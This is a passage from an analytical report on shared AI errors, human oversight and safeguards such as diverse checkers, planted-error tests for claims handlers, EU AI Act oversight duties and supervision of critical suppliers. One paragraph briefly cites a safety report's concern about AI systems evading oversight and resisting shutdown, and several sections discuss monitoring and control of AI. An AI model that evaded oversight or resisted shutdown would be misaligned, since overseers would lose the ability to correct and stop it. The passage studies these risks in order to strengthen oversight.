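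Kulveit and colleagues expect that attempts to stop this will create new dependence. If a government taxes AI companies to support people who have lost their jobs, those people come to depend on a government that no longer needs their taxes. Claims handlers who lose their skill are a small part of this account, which is mainly about political and economic power. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a scenario closer to the failures discussed here, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society's resilience until a critical event causes a catastrophe.

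The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is more cautious. It warns that AI agents give people less chance to intervene before a failure does harm, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. But it treats loss of control as a separate problem, in which systems evade oversight and resist shutdown, and notes that experts disagree widely about how likely this is.

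Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that increases the danger but none that would check it. He argues that people interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back, so a smooth slide towards powerlessness is unlikely. That seems a fair criticism of the scenario's smoothness, but it is less fair to say that Kulveit and colleagues ignore resistance. They ask why people wouldn't notice and stop the process, and argue that companies would use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion. Jedlička doesn't show that resistance would come in time, and he expects that it could bring serious social conflict.

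Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are more confident that institutions will adapt. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they accept that if a person has to approve every AI decision, either that person will tend to approve without really checking or a less safe competitor will win. They therefore favour other controls, including audits, monitoring, reversible actions, and automatic stops when a system passes a safety limit. They expect firms to use these because badly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business, and they want regulation to make firms pay for harm that would otherwise fall on others.

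Narayanan and Kapoor use self-driving cars as their example of market pressure. Waymo was cautious and did well, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Narayanan and Kapoor think the firms' safety records helped cause these outcomes. The example is persuasive for cars because a crash is hard to miss. Market pressure works less well on errors that customers never discover, and Narayanan and Kapoor say that buyers often find it hard to judge safety.

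They also argue that AI spreads slowly, because firms have to build products, reorganise work and deal with regulation. In the institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they apply this argument mainly to jobs, and rely on resilience against misuse. Slow adoption across the economy would give regulators time to learn, but checking can decline quickly inside a firm that has already adopted AI, as it did at the software company that He and colleagues studied.

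Narayanan and Kapoor see one exception that resembles monoculture. An AI agent that controlled almost every consumer device could destroy data on a catastrophic scale, and its owner's eventual bankruptcy would do little to make up for the loss. They recommend avoiding such concentration and spreading defences across society. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* extends the case for resilience to more diffuse harms, because institutions will have to respond to effects that nobody can foresee.

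The main disagreement is over whether the people and institutions that correct AI's mistakes will stay independent of AI and strong enough to act. Christiano and Kulveit et al. expect that independence to erode as firms and governments automate more of their work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep control and to develop better ways of exercising it, but some of the methods they list, such as using language models to judge whether an action is safe, depend on that independence. Dung and Mai (2025) similarly argue that combining several techniques for preventing AI from doing harm helps only to the extent that the techniques don't all fail together.

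Narayanan and Kapoor's confidence seems most justified where a mistake soon harms someone who can prove it and complain to an independent body, such as a litigant faced with an invented precedent. But if two hospitals use the same model and both miss a patient's tumour, the patient may not learn of the mistake until treatment is no longer possible.

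## How to keep checks independent and checkers in practice

If two hospitals miss a patient's tumour, the patient can't report the error in time, so the hospitals need their own checks to catch it. An organisation can choose checks that fail on different cases, keep its checkers in practice, and arrange to hear about errors that others find. These measures address different causes of failure, so an organisation that adopts only one may remain exposed to the other causes.

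| Safeguard | What it acts on | Main cost | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second supplier | Outages and some shared errors | Another contract, more false alarms | Tests show modest gains in independence |
| A check that works differently | Shared errors | Someone has to write the rules | Small experiments |
| Training models to fail differently | Shared errors | More training data | Mathematical proofs |
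| Unaided practice | Loss of skill | Slower work | Observational studies of pilots |
| Planted errors | Inattention and hidden loss of skill | Staff time | Mostly laboratory studies |
| Legal duties to oversee AI | Checkers without training or authority | Compliance work | None yet for the EU's postponed duties |
| Supervision of suppliers | Outages | Audits and compliance work | Too recent to judge |
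| Shared error reports | Errors that outlast their discovery | Staff time, some loss of secrecy | No measurements for AI errors |

### Choosing a second checker

A second supplier gives the best protection against outages, provided the two don't share a cloud host. Wraight (2026), in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*, reports that the payments company Form3 runs its services on several cloud providers at once. A second supplier helps less with shared wrong answers, because errors from different companies' models still tend to coincide. Much of the gain from a second AI reviewer may also come from its being better than the first, rather than from its independence.

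An insurer may have to choose between an accurate second checker and a more independent one. If two checkers have miss rates p₁ and p₂, the earlier formula for joint misses becomes

joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose the first AI judge misses 5 percent of wrong drafts. The insurer could add a similar model or a check that works differently.

| Second checker | Its own miss rate | Correlation with the first | Errors that both miss |
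|---|---|---|---|
| Similar model | 5% | 0.5 | 2.6% |
| Different kind of check | 10% | 0.1 | 1.2% |
| Different kind of check | 20% | 0.1 | 1.9% |
| Different kind of check | 35% | 0.1 | 2.8% |

The check in the second row misses twice as many errors as the similar model when each works alone, but it lets through fewer than half as many when paired with the first judge. At a correlation of 0.1, the second checker could miss up to about 32 percent of errors before the similar model became the better choice.

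Changing supplier usually brings a smaller gain in independence. In Chen's mixture of standard tests, the average correlation was 0.53 between models from the same company and 0.46 between models from different companies. With those correlations, switching companies justifies only a small loss of accuracy, and an insurer should choose the other company's model only if it misses fewer than about 6.4 percent of errors.

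A less accurate checker may also flag more correct drafts. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 drafts are wrong, and the check in the second row flags 10 percent of correct drafts instead of 5 percent. Compared with the similar model, it stops about 0.3 more wrong payments and raises 49 more false alarms. If each false alarm takes ten minutes to resolve, stopping each extra error takes about 28 hours of work. That work is probably worthwhile for a £6,000 payment but not for a £60 one. The weaker check is also a worse backup, because it would miss 10 percent of errors on a day when the first judge was down.

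To get a correlation as low as 0.1, the insurer will probably need a different method as well as a different supplier. A program that compares repair dates with policy dates can't misread the plumber's prose, but it catches only the errors somebody has written a rule for.

### Training models to fail on different cases

An organisation that trains its own models might try to make them fail on different cases. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) examines whether a developer with only one set of training data can produce several accurate models that rarely all fail on the same case. The answer depends on whether the errors come from gaps in the data or from random choices during training, such as a model's starting values.

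Random choices can't fill a gap in the data. Suppose one claim in 1,000 involves a new type of pipe joint, and an insurer trains its models on 1,000 past claims. The chance that none of those claims involves the joint is 0.999 to the 1,000th power, or about 37 percent. If none does, every model trained on them could make the same mistake. With 5,000 past claims, the chance that none involves the joint falls to 0.7 percent.

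Cohen and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, no training method can avoid this need for extra data. A developer may need to multiply the data by a factor that grows with log(1/γ) to keep the chance that all the models fail on a case below a limit γ (gamma). In the pipe-joint example, each tenfold reduction in the chance of a gap takes about 2,300 more claims.

Training several models on the same data can help when the errors come from random choices. The main result applies to training methods whose answers hardly depend on which data they happen to receive. Let u be the chance that a method's answer to a case changes when it receives a fresh set of data but makes the same random choices. Let q be its chance of getting the case wrong, which must be below one half. If the developer trains k models on one set of data, each with new random choices, the chance that they all fail on the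 case is at most

(2q + √u)^k

This limit holds for at least a fraction 1 − √u of the data sets the developer might have drawn. If q is 5 percent and u is 1 percent, then for at least 90 percent of those data sets, all three models fail together at most 0.8 percent of the time.

If changing the data rarely changes the answer, most errors must come from the random choices. The developer can make those choices again for each model, so the errors can vary between models.

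Stability of this kind takes a great deal of data. Cohen and colleagues consider it more practical for a developer with that much data to train each model on a separate share, unless the developer needs stability for some other reason. If each share is big enough to keep q at 5 percent, three models all fail on the case only 0.0125 percent of the time. Splitting a fixed amount of data makes each model less accurate, but Cohen and colleagues show that two models trained on separate halves can still have a better worst-case guarantee against joint failure than one model trained on all the data and used twice.

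These results are theoretical and cover only yes-or-no decisions. The guarantee for two halves also assumes that some rule available to the model is always right, which is unlikely for insurance claims.

A bigger limitation for most insurers is that they adapt a base model somebody else trained. Suppose one base model in ten has a blind spot for slow leaks that survives any adaptation. Three models built on the same base will all have the blind spot 10 percent of the time, but three built on independently trained bases will all have it only 0.1 percent of the time. Cohen and colleagues prove that if the later training is independent, sharing a randomly trained base can raise the chance of joint failure but can't lower it. To solve that problem, insurers need a different base rather than a cleverer adaptation, but they often don't know how a base was trained.

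### Minimum practice for checkers

Some regulators already require people who work with automation to stay in practice. Gan and Gan describe the American rules for nuclear reactors, under which a licensed operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each calendar quarter to keep active status. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning. Operators also take an annual operating test and practise handling specified abnormal events, on a simulator where necessary. American airline pilots must have made at least three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the past 90 days.

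Recent practice may matter more than long experience. Gan and Gan cite a 2016 study in which Haslbeck and Hoermann measured how well 126 randomly selected airline pilots flew a precision approach by hand. Recent flying predicted performance better than total flight experience or time since flight school did. The study was observational, so other differences between the pilots could explain part of the result.

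A rule that requires a set amount of activity can fail to exercise the skill people are losing. In the simulator study by Casner and colleagues, pilots had more trouble keeping track of the flight than controlling the aircraft. A requirement to perform three take-offs and landings gives them little practice at navigation.

A regulator may not know how much practice people get. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often. Three years later, the Transportation Department's Inspector General found that the agency could not determine how often pilots did so. The agency also had no process to ensure that pilots who had trained to use and monitor automation remained proficient at manual flight.

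An insurer could require its handlers to settle a few claims without seeing the AI's draft. Suppose it handles 1,000 claims a day, and settling one from scratch takes an hour while reviewing a draft takes ten minutes. Settling 5 percent of claims from scratch would add about 42 hours of work a day, or about five extra handlers.

Some of that money would also pay for information about the AI. The insurer could still have the AI draft those claims, hide the drafts from the handlers, and compare them with the handlers' decisions afterwards. Any disagreement might reveal an AI error that a handler would have approved if shown the draft, keeping it out of the error log.

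Ordinary claims give little practice with rare errors. If 21 handlers shared the 50 hand-settled claims each day, each would settle about 600 a year and would meet a problem that occurs once in 2,000 claims only about once every three years. Simulated cases can provide this practice. Gan and Gan cite research in which simulation with deliberate practice taught specific medical skills better than traditional clinical training. They caution that organisations have to check for each task whether exercises cover the range of cases that people meet in routine work.

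Everyone on whom a decision depends also needs this practice. Submissions to ICLR, an AI research conference, rose by 59.8 percent between 2024 and 2025, and its list of reviewers more than doubled. But the number of area chairs, who weigh the reviews and help make decisions, rose by only 31.9 percent, so the number of submissions per area chair rose from 11.6 to 14.1. An insurer could likewise have enough practised claims handlers but too few senior staff to resolve difficult claims.

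### Testing people with planted errors

Airports test baggage screeners during ordinary work. Software inserts images of weapons or bombs into X-rays of real bags, then notifies the screener that the threat was artificial. This method, called threat image projection, gives screeners practice and lets managers see who misses the planted images.

It's much harder to tell how far planted images improve the detection of real bombs, because real bombs are too rare for an airport to calculate a miss rate. The laboratory experiments with planted targets are somewhat encouraging, but a screener who gets good at spotting planted pistols may still miss an unfamiliar explosive.

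An insurer could run a similar test on its claims handlers. This version follows the steps that Gan and Gan propose:

1. Choose a specific error, such as paying for a slow leak, and decide what evidence handlers would still have if the AI judge failed.
2. Collect files that the handlers haven't seen and for which independent experts have established the right decision. Plant the error in some of the drafts and leave the others correct.
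3. Have each handler review one set of drafts with the AI judge's verdict and a comparable set without it.
4. Count missed errors and false alarms in both sets, and calculate d′ for each.
5. Score the AI judge alone on the same files.
6. Repeat the test with new files at regular intervals, and record how much unaided work and training each handler has done in between.

Scoring the judge separately shows whether the handler adds anything to it. If the handler's d′ is 1.5, the judge's is 2, and their evidence is independent, the handler should reach √(1.5² + 2²), or 2.5, with the judge's help. A score of only 2 would mean that the pair does no better than the judge alone. The handler may be deferring to the judge, or both may be missing the same errors. A judge that gives only "pass" or "fail" could also cause part of the shortfall, because the handler can't see the judge's confidence.

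Repeating the judge's own test on current files can reveal an unnoticed fault. If an update makes the judge worse at recognising slow leaks, its d′ for those errors will fall, even if the service runs normally.

The results for an individual handler are imprecise. A handler who catches 50 percent of errors and flags 5 percent of correct drafts has a true d′ of 1.645. A test with 100 faulty drafts and 100 correct ones estimates this with a standard error of about 0.25, so 95 percent of such tests would give a result between roughly 1.16 and 2.13. At the same false-alarm rate, those scores correspond to catching 31 to 69 percent of errors. Using 400 correct drafts reduces the standard error to 0.16, because most of the uncertainty comes from the small number of false alarms.

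Measuring a loss of skill is harder still, because chance affects the results of both the first and second tests. With 100 drafts of each kind in each test, the insurer would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in one handler's d′ only if the fall were at least about 1. At a 5 percent false-alarm rate, that means going from catching 50 percent of errors to 16 percent. By pooling results from 20 handlers who had each reviewed different files, the insurer could detect an average drop from 50 to about 41 percent. The test is therefore more useful for finding out whether a department is losing skill than for identifying which handler needs retraining.

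A test of 200 files takes about 33 hours at ten minutes each, and twice that if the handler does it both with and without the judge. Hiding the planted errors in normal work would take less of the handler's time. However, at one planted error per 100 files, a handler who reviews 48 files a day would take about 210 working days to see 100 of them. Planting errors more often would speed up the test but might make handlers more alert than usual. The insurer must also remove every planted error before a payment goes out.

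### What EU law requires of overseers

*Article 14* of the EU AI Act requires suppliers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system safely. Suppliers must also provide the system in a way that helps overseers stay aware of automation bias.

Article 14 goes further for systems that identify people remotely from features such as their faces. An organisation may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with possible exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum. The rule guards against one person's carelessness, but it offers less protection if the photograph is so blurred that both people are likely to make the same mistake.

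Gan and Gan explain that Article 26 requires organisations using high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. But the Act doesn't specify how those people are to stay competent once AI does the routine work, or how anyone should verify that they could manage without one of their automated tools. It also sets no minimum amount of unaided work like the one for reactor operators.

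The AI Act's duty to help people remain aware of automation bias may not achieve much by itself. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law's focus on suppliers doesn't adequately address the design and working conditions that cause the bias, and that the awareness duty is hard to enforce. The doctors in the Pakistani trial had all trained in evaluating AI, but errors in ChatGPT's advice lowered their scores.

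Many of these duties will take effect later than planned. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 moved the date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for many stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for employment, education and credit assessment, according to the National Law Review. For AI built into products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*. A system that handles household insurance claims is probably not high-risk, because the insurance entry on the Act's list covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance.

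Regulators will also have to decide what counts as proof of compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes options ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments that measure whether oversight works. Regulators can use a checklist to confirm that a handler has a training certificate and a stop button, but they need a test with known errors to find out whether the handler would notice a reason to press the button.

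### Does compulsory oversight legitimise bad systems?

Ben Green, a researcher on government algorithms, argued in 2022 that laws requiring human oversight can do harm. He examined 41 policies and found that they assumed people could oversee algorithms effectively, although the evidence suggested that people often couldn't. Under such a policy, an agency might adopt a flawed algorithm because a person would nominally be in charge. If the algorithm did harm, the agency and its supplier could blame the overseer. Green proposed that agencies should first have to justify using the algorithm and provide evidence that the planned oversight would work, and that the public should be able to review their case.

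Gaube and colleagues accept much of the criticism. They warn that poorly designed oversight can create an illusion of control by giving people responsibility without the means to prevent harm. But they think organisations can do better by assigning oversight deliberately, giving people enough time and authority, and spreading the work among several people. For example, a hospital's compliance officer could order a model to be retrained in response to patients' reports, so that the radiologist wouldn't be the only safeguard.

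Defenders of the AI Act can also point out that human oversight is only one of its requirements. Article 14 particularly targets risks that remain after a supplier has met the other requirements, so a supplier can't use a person's approval to excuse a badly built system.

These replies are convincing only if someone enforces the other requirements and measures whether the overseers catch errors. A test with planted errors would answer part of Green's objection, because it would expose a checker who approves everything. It wouldn't settle whether agencies should use the algorithm at all, which Green wants them to consider first.

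### Rules for critical suppliers

Financial regulators have begun to supervise some of the technology companies that many banks and insurers depend on. In the United Kingdom, the Treasury chooses these "critical third parties", and the Bank of England and two other regulators oversee them. The first four designations took effect on 13 July 2026 and covered Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle. On 17 November the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3, as Wraight reports.

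None of the nine designated companies is a specialist AI developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Parliament's Treasury Committee had recommended in January that the Treasury designate critical AI and cloud providers. After the first designations, the committee said that specific AI companies might need to be designated too, according to Mondaq's *UK Designates First Technology Providers Under The Critical Third Parties Regime*. Some of the nine also sell access to AI models, but the regulators oversee only particular services that matter to the whole financial sector, so designating a cloud company doesn't necessarily cover the models that run on its computers.

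The European Union has similar powers under its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA). Its financial regulators designated 19 companies in 2025, and as of 2 December 2026 the list included no company that specialises in AI, according to Reuters' *AI companies will likely come under EU financial supervision, regulators say*. Marc Andries, who directs joint oversight under DORA, expected AI companies to meet the criteria in future but gave no timetable.

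Providers on the list can still have outages. A Google Cloud outage affected several European financial firms for hours in October 2026, and Microsoft had a 24-hour outage in November. Both companies had been under the regime since the previous year. We can't tell from this whether supervision made other outages rarer or shorter.

The British rules also do little against shared wrong answers. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* explains that the regulators oversee only the resilience of the services. A model that responds promptly but misreads every plumber's note could therefore comply fully.

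Banks and insurers still have to manage the risks from their own suppliers. In July 2026 the EU's financial supervisors set out how they expect firms to handle the risks of the most advanced AI models, but their statement put no new legal duties on the models' developers, according to Mondaq's *Frontier AI And DORA*. Firms have to pass the requirements on to suppliers through contracts, which can include rights to audit a supplier and to leave it. A small insurer may struggle to get such terms from a large AI company.

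### Telling others about an error

Incident reports can help other organisations avoid the same error, but only if they arrive quickly and describe the error clearly. A claims handler who finds that a model misreads "dripping for months" in a claim note could send the supplier and other insurers an anonymised copy of the note, the model's version number and the correct decision. Each insurer could run the note through its own system the same day. Any insurer whose system also misread it could hold payments on similar claims, reopen old ones and keep the note as a permanent test.

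The EU already has a large reporting scheme for finance. Under DORA, financial firms reported 3,383 major technology incidents for 2025, an average of 0.18 per firm, according to the National Law Review's *ESAs Publish First Report on Major ICT-Related Incidents Under DORA*. About a third affected more than one country. According to Mondaq's *ESAs Publish First Annual Report On Major ICT-related Incidents Under DORA*, failures at outside suppliers caused about 29 percent of the incidents, so regulators can see from the reports how firms depend on others.

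Those reports would probably not expose a shared error in an AI model. DORA defines a major incident by its serious effect on the networks and information systems behind important functions, and a model that gives wrong answers may leave those systems running normally. The supervisors also publish only anonymous totals, once a year. An insurer could learn from these totals that supplier failures are common, but not that its own model gives wrong answers about slow leaks.

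The delay alone would lead to many more wrong decisions. The supervisors published the figures for 2025 on 3 June 2026, on average about 11 months after the incidents. Suppose one of a hundred insurers finds a shared error, and the other 99 each keep making 40 wrong decisions a month because of it. They would make about 44,000 more in 11 months, compared with about 900 if they were warned and corrected the error within a week.

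The AI Act's rules on reporting serious incidents with high-risk systems mainly cover grave consequences, such as deaths, serious damage to health or property, and violations of fundamental rights. A missed tumour might qualify, but a mistaken £6,000 payment for a kitchen floor almost certainly wouldn't, even if a hundred insurers had made the same mistake.

Charlotin's database of invented court citations is closer to what an insurer would need, because it is public and lists individual decisions. However, most American entries involving a lawyer don't name the AI tool. Courts publish their rulings anyway, whereas an insurer that reports an error reveals it to competitors and perhaps to customers who want their money back. Insurers would probably report more errors if the scheme kept their names confidential but published the test case and the model's version.
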